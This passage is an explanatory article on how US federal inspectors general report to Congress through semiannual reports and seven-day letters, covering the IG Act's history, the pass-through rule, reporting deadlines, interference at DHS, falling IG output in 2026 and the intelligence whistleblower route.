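# How inspectors general report to Congress through semiannual reports and seven-day letters

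## What inspectors general are and why they report to two masters

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a US federal agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports the findings to both its head and Congress. Most IGs work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, as amended (the IG Act), now chapter 4 of title 5 of the US Code. The Act gives them two formal ways to report to Congress: a routine report every six months and an urgent report for serious problems. In both cases, the IG gives the report to the agency head (the secretary, administrator, board or commission that runs the agency), who sends it to Congress. A constitutional dispute in 1977 helps explain why the reports go through the official under scrutiny.

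### The job

There were 70 statutory IGs in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). "Statutory" means that Congress created the post by law, so an agency cannot abolish it on its own. The IG Act governs 63 of the 70. Of those, 33 are in Cabinet departments and larger agencies, where the President appoints the IG and the Senate confirms them. The other 30 are in smaller bodies, mostly boards, commissions and government-sponsored enterprises, where the agency head appoints the IG. The remaining seven IGs work under separate laws. The President appoints two of them, both in intelligence, and agency heads appoint the other five, who work in legislative branch agencies such as the Library of Congress.

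In total, the President appoints 35 IGs, and the other 35 are chosen by the head of the organization they oversee. Whoever appoints an IG can generally remove that IG. For the 63 IGs under the IG Act, Congress must first receive 30 days' written notice with a "substantive rationale". If a board or commission runs the agency, two thirds of its members must also agree to the removal.

Inspectors general mainly conduct audits, inspections and investigations. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the three with the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose IG looked several times at how long veterans waited for medical care. An audit covered waiting times at multiple facilities across one of the department's regional networks. An inspection, which is narrower than an audit and has lighter rules on evidence and documentation, covered access to care and its quality in the department's Alaska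 health system. An investigation examined whether employees at a medical center in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated waiting times to meet their scheduling goals. Audits and inspections usually lead to recommendations about programmes, while investigations of people can lead to prosecution or the loss of a job.

IGs can read the agency's records, issue subpoenas for documents and hire their own staff. *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* (Kaiser and Duffy, 1998), a review of the Act's first twenty years, explains that the agency head has "general supervision" over the IG but generally may not block an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The heads of a few departments, such as Defense, may do so, but only for specified reasons such as national security.

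An IG cannot fix the problems they find. The Act bars IGs from running programmes, on the reasoning that someone who had run a programme could not later audit it impartially. An IG who discovers that an agency is wasting money or endangering people can only recommend a remedy and report the problem. IGs report suspected crimes to the Attorney General and everything else to the agency head and Congress, and their influence depends on what the agency head and Congress do with those reports.

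An inspector general's central duty under the Inspector General Act is to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about fraud and other serious problems, recommend corrective action, and report on the agency's progress in taking it. The Act imposes the duty to both recipients in one sentence, without ranking one above the other.

### The scandals behind the Act

Federal agencies had auditors long before they had IGs, and a 1950 law required agency heads to maintain internal audit. But *The Inspector General Act of 1978* (1988), the House Committee on Government Operations' ten-year review of the 1978 law, recounts that these auditors often lacked independence. From the late 1950s, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined internal audit at 18 departments and agencies and several other bodies. In most cases, it found that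 the auditor reported to an official who also ran the activities under audit. The committee's own inquiries in the 1960s and 1970s found auditors who could not open an audit without their superiors' approval, and some activities that nobody had ever audited.

Congress learned from two episodes at the Department of Agriculture, about a decade apart. Over nearly ten years, several of the department's audit and investigative units had looked into the dealings of the Texas businessman Billie Sol Estes, but they hardly communicated with one another, and nobody took effective action until a newspaper ran the story. The department responded in 1962 by putting its auditors and investigators under a single inspector general who reported to the secretary. By most accounts the office worked well. Then in 1974 a new secretary, Earl Butz, abolished it and split up its work, which he could do because the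 office had no basis in law. A later secretary, Bob Bergland, restored it in 1977, but its abolition had exposed what the committee's review called the "fatal flaw" of an inspector general who exists at the pleasure of the agency head.

Meanwhile, the committee had spent more than a year examining the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, whose central investigative unit had ten investigators and a ten-year backlog of cases. Congress gave that department a statutory IG in 1976 and the new Department of Energy another in 1977. Hearings that summer revealed similar weaknesses elsewhere, and the committee recommended IGs for 12 more departments and agencies. According to Kaiser and Duffy, the final impetus was a scandal at the General Services Administration, which manages the government's buildings and purchasing. The IG Act became law on 12 October 1978.

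The Congressional Research Service quotes the Senate committee that handled the bill on the principle behind it: auditors have an "inherent conflict of interest" when they work under the person whose programmes they audit. Having auditors report to the agency head removes that conflict with middle managers, but it does not help when the agency head causes a problem or would prefer to leave it alone. An IG needs someone else to tell about those problems, and the House sponsors had Congress in mind.

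### The constitutional objection

Representatives L. H. Fountain and Jack Brooks introduced their bill, H.R. 2819, on 1 February 1977. It went much further than the eventual Act. Each IG would have reported directly to Congress, without clearance from the agency head or anyone else in the executive branch, and would have had to give Congress any further documents it requested. IGs would also have had to report "flagrant abuses or deficiencies" within seven days of discovering them.

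Twenty days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the Attorney General that the bill was unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Inspector General Legislation* (1977), mainly argues that the President's executive power under the Constitution includes control over the officials who carry out the laws and the right to coordinate what the executive branch tells Congress. An IG is one of those officials and works under an agency head. If the law also requires the IG to bypass the agency head and report directly to Congress, the opinion argues, the IG is "neither fish nor fowl" and has "divided and possibly inconsistent obligations" to two branches of government.

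Two narrower objections followed from this. The first was that an IG with access to everything in the agency and an unqualified duty to give Congress whatever it asked for would leave the President no chance to claim executive privilege (the right to withhold some internal information from Congress), even over an ongoing criminal investigation. The second was that requiring the President to explain to Congress why he had dismissed an IG would restrict his power to remove his own appointees.

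The department also objected to the duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed", because it thought a legislature should not continuously supervise agencies. This was its weakest argument, as it partly conceded by acknowledging that Congress had already enacted numerous laws with similar requirements and that many were in force.

Its remedy was to make the IG clearly subordinate to the agency head. Congress could ask for reports on an agency's problems, but they should come from the agency head, who must keep "the power of supervision over the contents". This would have met the constitutional concern but defeated the bill's purpose, because an agency head who controls a report's contents can remove anything embarrassing. Congress would have received only the agency's own account of itself, which it could already get.

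The Act that passed the following year lies between the two positions.

| Matter | House bill, February 1977 | What the Justice Department wanted | IG Act, October 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | IG sends them directly to Congress | Agency head sends them and controls the contents | Agency head sends them unaltered within 30 days and may add comments |
| Flagrant problems | Report reaches Congress within 7 days of discovery | Allow for claims of executive privilege, or drop the rule | IG tells the agency head, who sends the report unaltered within 7 days and may add comments |
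| Dismissal of an IG | President gives Congress the reasons | Drop the rule | President gives Congress the reasons |

Congress routed both kinds of report through the agency head, as the Justice Department wanted, but refused to give the executive branch control over the text. Under this pass-through rule, the agency head may comment on an IG's formal report but may not change it. Comparing the department's opinion with the Act strongly suggests a compromise, though this is an inference. The agency head keeps a place in the chain of command, sees the criticism before Congress does and can reply to it, while Congress gets the IG's own words. The rule is also practical because the agency head is usually the person best placed to correct the problem. Its weakness is that delivery depends on an official who may wish the report did not exist.

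Congress overruled the department on dismissals, but for a long time this had little effect. On 20 January 1981, his first day in office, President Reagan removed every serving IG. In his letters to the leaders of the two chambers, he gave no specific reasons and said only that he needed "the fullest confidence" in each appointee. The House Committee on Government Operations found that most of the posts then stood empty for nearly six months. Congress did not require more detail in the notice until 2022, and the president can still remove an IG without its agreement.

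### The two formal routes

In the routine semiannual report, the IG summarises the office's work, including recommendations the agency has not yet carried out. The agency head forwards the report to the relevant committees of Congress. IGs told the House committee in the 1980s that this was their main formal means of keeping Congress informed.

The seven-day letter is for emergencies. An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, abuses or deficiencies must report them immediately to the agency head, who then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress. The requirement covers 68 of the 70 statutory IGs. The IGs of the Capitol Police and the Government Accountability Office are exempt but may still send such letters.

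### Contact outside the formal routes

An IG may also speak to Congress directly, without going through the agency head. The Act requires IGs to keep Congress informed by means of the required reports "and otherwise". Kaiser and Duffy read "otherwise" as covering testimony at hearings, meetings with members and their staff, and information and reports that the IG gives directly to members and committees. The pass-through rule applies to the semiannual report and the seven-day letter, but not to direct contact such as a telephone call.

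Presidents have tolerated this reading. Guidance from the George W. Bush White House listed the two formal reports and added that IGs may testify or brief committee staff on request. It said that, depending on the issues, IGs might be able to show their statements to agency management before a hearing, a much milder position than the clearance the Justice Department had wanted in 1977. Much of what an IG finds also reaches Congress without the agency head's help. Since 2016, the law has required IGs to send any document recommending corrective action to both the agency head and the responsible congressional committees, and to post it online within three days of giving the agency head the final version.

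A 1989 Justice Department opinion concluded that the Act does not require IGs to disclose confidential information about open criminal investigations, so a committee that asks about one may learn very little. IGs also differ in how much contact they have with Congress. The House committee's 1988 review described "extensive informal contact" between IGs and Congress in day-to-day work, but found signs that some IGs sent in their semiannual reports and had no other dealings with the committees that oversaw their agencies.

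Informal contact also requires an IG who is free from management interference. The IG at the Environmental Protection Agency lacked that freedom in the office's early years. By 1983 the administrator's office controlled the letters that members of Congress sent to the IG and the IG's replies, and it approved the IG's new hires. Charles Dempsey, the IG whom the government borrowed from the housing department to repair the office, said it had never been independent.

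## How semiannual reports work and what Congress does with them

Section 405 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets the schedule for the semiannual report and lists what it must include, though the IG may add more.

### The calendar

The reporting periods end on 31 March and 30 September, the middle and end of the government's fiscal year. The IG has a month to write the report and give it to the agency head. The agency head has 30 days from receipt to send it to the relevant committees of Congress, with their own report, and another 60 days to make both public. The law still provides for copies "upon request and at a reasonable cost", though IGs now post the reports on their websites.

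| Step | First half of fiscal year | Second half of fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 1 October to 31 March | 1 April to 30 September |
| IG gives the report to the agency head by | 30 April | 31 October |
| Agency head sends it to Congress by | 30 May | 30 November |
| Agency head makes it public by | 29 July | 29 January |

Semiannual reports can reach Congress months after auditors find a problem. If an IG's auditors find a serious problem on 1 April and everyone uses the full time allowed, Congress reads about it on 30 November, 243 days later. For a problem found on 30 September, the wait is 61 days. At that pace, the average wait over the whole period is about 152 days, or five months, and the public may have to wait 60 days longer than Congress.

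Those figures assume that the IG includes a problem in the report for the period when auditors first spot it. If the office finishes the audit first, it may leave the problem for the next report, and the wait can be well over 243 days. But a committee may hear sooner through a telephone call or its own copy of the IG's recommendations. A committee that first learns of an alarming problem from a semiannual report has probably missed it in every faster source.

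### Three terms that are easy to misread

Much of a semiannual report is about money and recommendations, and its tables are hard to follow without three terms that the law defines.

A "questioned cost" is spending that an IG's office challenges because auditors think it broke a law, a regulation or the terms of a contract or grant, found too little paperwork to support it, or consider its purpose unnecessary or unreasonable. At that stage, no one has established that the money is lost. For example, the Justice Department IG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an audit of two federal grants, totaling $2,338,000, that helped Maryland compensate victims of crime. The auditors questioned $151,603, including $4,400 in payments to victims that lacked supporting documents.

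A "management decision" is the agency's formal answer to an audit. Managers evaluate the findings and decide what, if anything, to do about them. If they agree that the government should not bear a questioned cost, it becomes a "disallowed cost", which the agency then recovers or writes off. A 1994 law gives the agency head six months from the date of the IG's report to decide on every finding.

"Final action" means that the agency has completed everything its managers decided was necessary. The deadline is 12 months from the date of the IG's report, and if the agency misses it, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report until the work is finished. If managers decide that no action is necessary, however, final action occurs at the moment they decide. The tables of final action therefore make an agency that accepts an audit's findings and spends three years fixing the problem look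 worse than one that rejects them. Judging an agency from those tables requires looking at what its managers refused to do as well as what they left unfinished.

### What the report must contain

The current list has 16 items, which fall into four groups by purpose.

| Purpose | What the IG must include |
|---|---|
| Tell Congress what the office found | Significant problems and the related recommendations; significant investigations closed; convictions; a list of audits, inspections and evaluations with their dollar values; certain information on the agency's financial systems; investigative statistics and how the office compiled them; proven misconduct by senior officials |
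| Show what the agency did about it | Every earlier recommendation that the agency has not carried out, with the potential savings; management decisions on earlier reports |
| Expose pressure on the IG and on whistleblowers | Attempts to interfere with the office, including refusals of information; retaliation against whistleblowers and what happened to the official responsible |
| Let others check the IG | Results of reviews by other IGs' offices and any advice still outstanding; reviews this office carried out of others; closed work that the office never made public |

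The agency head's accompanying report gives the agency's comments and shows how much disallowed money the agency recovered and how much it wrote off. It must also explain why any action is still incomplete more than a year after managers decided on it. If the agency settled with an official who the IG found had retaliated against a whistleblower, the agency head must tell Congress, even if the settlement was confidential.

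### Why the printed law shows 22 items

The list of 22 items in section 405 of the printed Code is out of date. The annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2022, replaced the first 12 items in the IG Act's list with six and renumbered the other ten, making 16 in total. Four days later, a second law repealed the IG Act and re-enacted it as part of title 5. Its drafters had worked from the Act as it stood on 19 October 2021, so the re-enacted section contains the old list. The Code's editors print the missing changes in a note headed "Amendments not shown in text". IGs follow the shorter list. The Justice Department OIG, for example, indexes its 2026 report to the 16 items.

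Most of the changes reorganized the existing requirements. The old list required statistical tables that sorted reports by whether managers had made a decision before the period, during it or not at all, with dollar totals for each group. The new list requires the same kind of information for each report, and IGs can link to anything they have already published online. The new list is broader in one respect, because IGs must now identify all recommendations that the agency has left undone, not only the "significant" ones.

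The old list required the IG to report any significant management decision with which the IG disagreed. The new list requires information about management decisions on earlier reports but does not mention disagreement, a deletion that seems to have received less attention than it deserves. An IG can still report a disagreement, because the list is only a minimum, but can no longer tell an irritated agency head that the law requires it.

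### Describing interference

One required item is a "detailed description" of any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG office's independence, including budget constraints "designed to limit the capabilities" of the office and incidents in which the agency resisted the IG's work or restricted or significantly delayed access to information. For those incidents, the IG must also give the agency's justification. Under the 2022 amendments, the same item also includes a summary of each report the IG has made to the agency head about refusals of information or help.

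The IG writes a report on the agency's failings and relies on the agency head to deliver it to Congress. The pass-through rule forbids the agency head to alter the report but does not prevent late delivery.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent one semiannual report to Congress late, though the motive is unknown. The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari (2025), wrote in *From the Desk of Inspector General* that he submitted his report for April to September 2024 to the department on 31 October, the last permitted day. The report described delays and denials of access to the department's information, including 16 instances in which trouble getting data had directly affected his office's legal duties. The law gives the department 30 days to send the report to Congress, but it took 77, sending it on 16 January 2025, four days before the administration responsible left office.

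A year later, under a different administration, the same IG was again having trouble getting information, and the semiannual report was even slower to appear. He asked Secretary Kristi Noem for help on 19 December 2025, and the department's general counsel wrote a letter about it on 30 January. In March 2026 the DHS OIG took the dispute, the most serious matter it had to raise about its own independence, to congressional committees in an ordinary letter. The IG objected that the department's proposed approach would expose an investigation to people who had no need to know about it and who might be connected to those under investigation. The semiannual report for the period ending 31 March 2026, which included all of these events, had still not come out by the middle of August, more than five months after the letter.

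The item also depends on an IG who is willing to use it. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an August 2026 account by a Washington news outlet, drew on 11 current and former staff members of IGs' offices, who described new IGs boosting the president and his appointees in ways that violated the independence of their offices. Such an IG is unlikely to describe interference in detail, and might not regard it as interference at all. An entry of "Nothing to report" under this heading is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that no interference occurred.

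If interference takes the form of removing the IG, the IG cannot write the next report. Congress provided for this in the 2022 amendments, which require the acting IG to send the committees an outline of the office's open investigations and other work within 15 days of the removal. For investigations, the outline gives the type of offence and the part of the agency involved, so a committee can at least ask later what became of them.

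### Whether Congress uses the reports

The best evidence on this dates from 1999, when the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) published *Inspectors General*. GAO checked whether 112 semiannual reports met the law's requirements, 52 from presidentially appointed IGs and 60 from IGs at smaller bodies. It also asked IGs, agency managers and congressional staff how useful the reports were and what should change.

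GAO found that 102 of the 112 reports, about 91%, covered all 12 areas the law then required. It also looked at how the reports dealt with government-wide problems. Of the 52 reports by presidentially appointed IGs, 38 discussed information technology, as did 26 of the other 60. Far fewer in either group discussed computer security or the year 2000 bug, which was then an urgent problem, and the law did not require them to discuss either.

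Congressional staff mostly found the reports useful. They used them to prepare for hearings and to see what the IGs and the agencies were doing, and were content to receive them twice a year. But they wanted more information on the systemic problems facing each agency's management and on whether the agency was carrying out the IG's recommendations.

IGs and agency managers were less happy with the reports, and generally agreed that they should be shorter and concentrate on the significant issues. Managers said the reports were not very useful to them because they covered all the work of the past six months, which sometimes made it hard to pick out what mattered. Both groups strongly favored one report a year, although about half of the IGs at the smaller bodies wanted to keep two.

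The split is understandable because committee staff can read only the few pages they need, while the IG's office has to write the whole report and the agency has to respond to it. GAO also asked for opinions, and it is easy to call a report useful when someone else has to produce it. A count of hearings that began with a semiannual report would be stronger evidence, but GAO did not set out to produce one. Still, preparing for hearings is a specific and plausible use, since a committee about to question a secretary would want a list of what the department has failed to fix.

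Other assessments from the period are less favourable. In *Inspector general reports as instruments of governmental accountability*, Thelma Freides (1992) examined what the reports conveyed about the quality of administration in federal agencies. She found that they were very detailed but generalised very little and were poorly distributed to the public. She also found that they contained a large amount of significant information available from no other public source. The House committee's 1988 review had noticed that some IGs sent in their reports but had little other contact with Congress, which probably made the reports easier to ignore.

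The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs recommended a bill by Senator Susan Collins that would have replaced the two reports a year with a single annual one. The annual report would have focused on the programmes most vulnerable to fraud and waste, the most significant audits and investigations, and the audits that managers had not yet answered. The committee's *Inspector General Act Amendments of 1999* (2000) said IGs had "dutifully submitted voluminous documents twice yearly" and called the results "at times" of "questionable value". Fourteen months earlier, GAO had reported that congressional staff were generally satisfied with the reports.

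The main argument for the change was that people might read one short report when they would not read two long ones. The expected savings were small. The committee printed a Congressional Budget Office estimate that simpler reporting would save less than $500,000 a year, or under about $8,500 for each of roughly 60 offices. At the time, IGs together received about $1.1 billion.

Annual reporting would have let problems take longer to reach Congress. If the agency head had kept the same 30 days, a problem found on 1 October could have taken until 30 November of the following year to reach Congress by this route, which is 425 days, compared with a maximum of 243 under the semiannual schedule. The version that the U.S. Senate passed partly addressed this delay by letting the chair or ranking member of a committee ask for an additional report, due on 30 April according to the text on GovInfo,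 the government's publishing site. The change to annual reporting never became law.

Congress instead kept the reports semiannual and lengthened the list of required items from the 12 areas of 1999 to 22, before cutting it to 16 in 2022. Some of the changes gave the staff roughly what they had asked GAO for in 1999, such as a full list of outstanding recommendations with the associated savings. The staff also wanted an account of what is wrong with the agency as a whole. That is harder to get from a list of required items, because someone has to judge which of 40 reports matter and what they have in common.

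### A report from 2026

The Justice Department OIG's report on October 2025 to March 2026 shows roughly what a committee now receives. William Blier, the deputy IG, signed it while performing the duties of the IG. The report opens with totals for the six months. The office issued 42 reports with 108 recommendations, received 7,571 allegations, opened 88 investigations (87 in a later table) and closed 104. There were 35 arrests, 42 convictions or guilty pleas, and 65 dismissals, resignations and other actions against employees, contractors or grantees.

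Summaries follow, arranged by the part of the department concerned. Many describe audits of individual grants, like the one in Maryland, and prosecutions of individual people. Others are about how the department exercises its powers. One, for example, criticised the FBI's Security Division for asking the Bureau's own employees vague and overly broad questions in certain security investigations. The office had already published this criticism on 14 January 2026, and a reader who waited for the semiannual report could have waited until 30 May, 136 days later. For finished work, the semiannual report now summarises what is already on the website.

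The pages on open recommendations are more valuable because they show what the department has done since. At the end of March, the department had not fully implemented 565 recommendations. The office marked 456 of these "resolved", a label likely to mislead outsiders because all 456 were still open. It marked only five as unresolved. The rest were on hold or with the office, or the department's response was not yet due.

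The office also names its three highest-priority recommendations. The oldest dated from July 2021, after the FBI mishandled allegations of sexual abuse by Lawrence Nassar, the former USA Gymnastics physician. The office asked the FBI to state more precisely when its employees must alert state and local authorities to allegations of crimes against children. It closed that recommendation on 23 April 2026, nearly five years later. The other two, both still open, called for a plan for a fully digital security camera system in federal prisons and a reliable way to work out how many staff each prison needs. Members of Congress can use entries like these at hearings because each provides a specific question to ask and the date of the recommendation.

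The index at the back of the report lists the 16 required items. Seven are marked "Nothing to Report", including interference and retaliation against whistleblowers. Nobody from the office testified before Congress during the six months.

### Falling output in 2026

IGs' offices have been producing fewer audit and investigative reports, which leaves them less to include in their semiannual reports. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the quality of government, used counts from Cabinet departments' semiannual reports to compare the six months to March 2026 with the averages for 2020 to 2024. The average department's IG issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. Audit reports fell at eleven departments and rose at two. The largest drops were 66% in audit reports at the Department of Education and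 59% in investigative reports at the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

The Partnership links the decline to staffing. By the end of May 2026, the average Cabinet department IG's office had 19% fewer people than in December 2024. The president had also fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet department IGs. A funding lapse that shut much of the government for 43 days in October and November 2025 may also help explain the decline, but the Partnership considers it only as a possible cause of late reports. The lapse covered nearly a quarter of the 182 days in the period, so an office that stopped work throughout it could have lost about as much output as the averages show.

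The shutdown probably does not explain the whole decline. The three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at Treasury, Education and Housing and Urban Development, lost between 25% and 31% of their staff and had the three steepest falls in investigative reports, all above 50%. A shutdown common to most departments does not easily explain why those three fell so much further than the rest. But three offices over six months provide only limited evidence. The figures for April to September 2026 should be a better test of how much of the decline was permanent.

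The reports have also been slow to appear. Those for the second half of fiscal 2025 became public an average of 106 days after the period ended, compared with the usual 53, though this is still within the 121 days that the law allows for all the steps together. The shutdown fell in the weeks when IGs write these reports and agency heads forward them, and the Partnership thinks it probably contributed to the delay. It did not delay every office. The Department of Energy OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress for Period Ending Sept. 30, 2025* (2025) is dated 1 December, the first working day after the deadline for sending it to Congress. The DHS report for the same period took nine months, about five more than the law permits. The DHS office, which had been through three funding lapses, blamed "unprecedented government shutdowns".

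Publication times returned to normal for most departments in the next round of reports. When a report is late, an outsider usually can't tell whether the IG was slow to write it or the agency head was slow to pass it on, because section 405 doesn't require anyone to publish the date the agency head received it. The 77 days are known only because Cuffari's bulletin gave both the date he delivered his 2024 report and the date the agency head passed it on. Requiring both dates on every report's cover page would take almost no effort.

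The fall in output makes the reports harder for Congress to interpret. An office with fewer auditors finds fewer problems and makes fewer recommendations, and after a while its list of open recommendations shrinks too. Its reports then look much like those for an agency that is fixing its problems. The best way for a committee to avoid confusing the two is to compare the numbers of audits and investigations with those from earlier years, as the Partnership did.

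More cuts may follow. Piper writes in *Weakening the watchdogs* that the president's fiscal 2027 budget would cut funding for Cabinet department IGs by an average of 12% from the 2024 level. Congress has so far declined to make such cuts on average. It is unclear whether such a cut belongs under the item on interference, because the law covers attempts by the agency and this request comes from the president. An IG would also have to conclude that its purpose was to limit the office rather than to save money.

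## How a seven-day letter travels from the inspector general to Congress

Section 405(e) of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the rule for the seven-day letter in two sentences. The first covers the IG's report to the agency head, and the second gives the agency head seven days to send it to Congress.

The law covers the seven-day letter in two sentences, while its rules on the semiannual report run for pages. The two sentences are broad enough for an IG to use in almost any emergency, but they leave a good deal unsettled at every step of the process.

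| Step | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IG learns of the problem | The problem must be "particularly serious or flagrant" and concern the agency's programmes and operations | How bad is bad enough, and how sure the IG must be |
| IG reports to the agency head | The IG must do so "immediately" | The number of days, and the contents of the report |
| Agency head sends the report to Congress | Seven calendar days; comments optional | What happens if the agency head does nothing |
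| Committees receive it | Nothing | Whether they reply, ask questions or hold a hearing |
| The public learns of it | Nothing | Whether anyone outside ever sees the letter |

### Deciding that a problem is serious enough

Section 405 defines seven terms, but "particularly serious or flagrant" is not one of them. The closest guidance is elsewhere in the IG Act, which requires IGs to keep Congress informed about "serious" problems and to describe "significant" ones in the semiannual report. A seven-day letter is presumably for something worse than either. An IG has to judge how much worse, and the same fraud might be catastrophic for a small commission but routine at the Pentagon.

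The IG also has to judge how much evidence is enough. The duty to report "immediately" begins when the IG "becomes aware" of a problem, so an office need not finish an audit first. But an IG who has heard an alarming allegation and not yet tested it could reasonably claim to be aware only of the allegation. One IG might write to the agency head that afternoon and another might investigate for six months, and both could defend their choice under the same sentence of the statute. Nobody outside the office can easily check whether an IG reported immediately, because only the office knows when it became aware of the problem.

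The problem must also relate to "the administration of programs and operations" of the agency. In 2019, the executive branch cited similar words in another law as its reason for withholding a complaint about the President, even though the phrase looks broad enough to cover nearly anything an agency does.

### Seven days on the agency head's desk

Once the agency head has the report, the agency has at most five working days to write its comments, because seven calendar days always include a weekend. The law allows no extension. Section 405(e) does not specify when the seven days begin. The corresponding rule for the intelligence community's IG counts from receipt, and Section 405(e) is most naturally read the same way.

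The Congressional Research Service and Kaiser and Duffy both say the agency head must forward the report "unaltered". Section 405(e) does not contain that word, but the reading is sound because the agency head must transmit "any such report", and a rewritten report would be a different one. There is no limit on the agency head's comments, which can include a rebuttal much longer than the letter.

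The most serious gap in section 405(e) concerns an agency head who keeps the letter instead of sending it to Congress. The section sets no penalty for this and does not name anyone else to deliver the report after a set number of days, so the IG has to improvise a way to get it there.

If the agency head has not forwarded the letter within seven days, the IG can telephone the committee. The pass-through rule does not cover direct contact, so the IG can tell committee staff that the letter exists and that the seven days have passed, and could probably give them the letter too. But the IG must be willing to go around the agency head without being able to cite a rule that requires it on the eighth day.

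The 2016 rule that IGs must send their recommendations directly to the committees and post them online may offer a stronger remedy. The rule has no exemption for seven-day letters, so on a plain reading, an IG who recommends corrective action in the letter must send it directly to Congress, whatever the agency head does, and publish it unless another law forbids that. An agency's lawyer could argue that the specific rule for urgent reports overrides the general one. The 2016 rule also would not cover a letter that only described a problem, though adding a recommendation would not usually be difficult.

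The earlier law on the Department of Energy's IG, which appears in a document on the Treasury OIG website, required that IG to report flagrant problems immediately to the secretary and, within seven days after that, directly to the committees. Delivery therefore did not depend on the secretary's cooperation, but the secretary could still have up to a week's notice, which is much of what the pass-through rule gives an agency head.

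### The clause against withholding

Section 405 also provides that, except for tax returns, nothing in the IG Act may be read to "authorize or permit the withholding of information from Congress".

Under the clause, an agency head cannot argue that the Act allows them to hold the letter because it must go through their office. The clause is probably more useful to the IG, because nobody can fairly treat the requirement to send the letter through the agency head as a ban on telling Congress by other means.

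The clause covers only the IG Act, however. It does not affect other secrecy laws or claims of executive privilege, which rely on the Constitution. It also sets no deadline or penalty and does not require any particular person to deliver anything. It would help an IG win an argument about what the Act means, but an agency head who wants to stall may not bother to argue.

Under a separate provision, an IG's section 405 reports may not include information that reveals a whistleblower's identity unless the whistleblower agrees. The IG may therefore have to leave out details that would help a committee judge the evidence.

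### After the letter arrives

Congress did not require a committee that receives a seven-day letter to acknowledge it, question the agency head or hold a hearing. This is normal for reports to Congress, and a law that ordered a committee to hold a hearing would be hard to enforce. The seven-day deadline applies only to delivering the letter to Congress, so a committee can leave it unread for more than seven days.

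Publishing a seven-day letter is also optional, since the 60-day deadline for publishing a semiannual report does not apply to it. Section 405 also does not permit publishing classified information, material that another law protects, or details of an open criminal investigation, which an urgent report is likely to contain. The semiannual report must describe significant problems, but its 16 required items do not include a list of the seven-day letters the IG sent. It should therefore describe the problem eventually, but may not mention that the IG considered it urgent.

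### Who has the duty, and who counts as the agency head

Five of the seven IGs outside the IG Act have the seven-day duty: those of the intelligence community, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Architect of the Capitol, the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office.

Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires the Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office, to forward the semiannual reports of the agency's inspector general (IG) to Congress within 30 days, but it has no equivalent of the seven-day letter for urgent problems. The IG can still write to a committee, because one purpose of the IG's office is to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems.

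The Capitol Police IG is in much the same position, except that its reports take a more complicated route. According to the statute as FindLaw prints it, a board appoints and supervises the IG, but the Chief of the Capitol Police counts as the agency head for semiannual reports. The IG therefore sends the reports to the Chief, who runs the force day to day, and the Chief sends them to the board and the committees.

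At other agencies, particularly the smaller ones under the IG Act, the head is often a board or commission. Section 405(e) has no procedure for members who disagree about what to tell Congress, and a divided commission could struggle to agree on comments within seven days. But a board may be more likely than a single secretary to forward the letter, because several people see it and any of them can object if the others try to withhold it.

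The intelligence community's IG, who oversees programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, has the best protection. The Director coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* contains the usual seven-day rule, with the Director as agency head and the two congressional intelligence committees as the main recipients. It also requires the IG to report directly and immediately to those committees in certain situations, including when an unresolved difference with the Director affects the IG's duties, when an investigation focuses on a senior intelligence official, and when the IG has tried every other way to obtain important documents without success.

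A clause on unresolved differences with the Director gives some IGs something close to a fallback route to Congress. If the Director refused to forward a letter, the IG would have a strong case that they had an unresolved difference. Most IGs work under the IG Act and have no such clause to invoke.

### When the problem is in the IG's own office

In 2022, Congress also added a seven-day rule for serious problems within an IG's own office. The rule relies on the Integrity Committee, the part of the IGs' national council that handles allegations of wrongdoing against IGs.

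If the committee's chair learns of particularly serious or flagrant problems in an IG's office, the chair must immediately report them to that IG. Under the 2022 amendments, as printed in the U.S. Code, the IG then has seven days to send the report, with any comments, to the President, the appropriate committees of Congress and the agency head.

Congress thus gave IGs the same awkward job it had given agency heads in 1978. An IG whose office is in serious trouble has to deliver the evidence, and the rule names no one else to do it if the IG fails to. Sending the report to three recipients protects against one of them ignoring it, but all three depend on the IG to send it.

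### A parallel route for intelligence employees

Two well-documented disputes involved a very similar pass-through rule, which Congress created for complaints by intelligence employees in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Employees with classified information about serious wrongdoing cannot safely telephone a committee, so the law lets them send the complaint to Congress through an IG and an agency head.

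The complaint must raise an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress or deliberate withholding of important facts about such an activity, and retaliation against an employee for reporting an urgent concern. A difference of opinion about policy does not count.

The employee gives the complaint to the IG, who has 14 days to decide whether it "appears credible". The IG sends the complaint and the decision to the agency head, who has seven days to forward them to the intelligence committees with any comments. If both meet their deadlines, the complaint reaches the committees within 21 days of the IG receiving it.

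In December 2024, Congress changed when the 14-day period starts. It used to start the day the IG received the complaint, according to an older ODNI guide, *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*. It now starts the day the employee confirms an intention to take the complaint to Congress, so filing a complaint without confirming that intention may not start it.

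The two routes differ in ways that matter when something goes wrong.

| Question | Seven-day letter | "Urgent concern" complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the problem? | The IG | An employee or contractor |
| How long does the IG have? | "Immediately", with no number of days | 14 days |
| How strong must the evidence be? | No stated standard | It must appear credible |
| How long does the agency head have? | 7 days | 7 days |
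| Who decides whether the matter qualifies? | The IG in practice, though the law does not give the IG the final word | The IG alone, since March 2022 |

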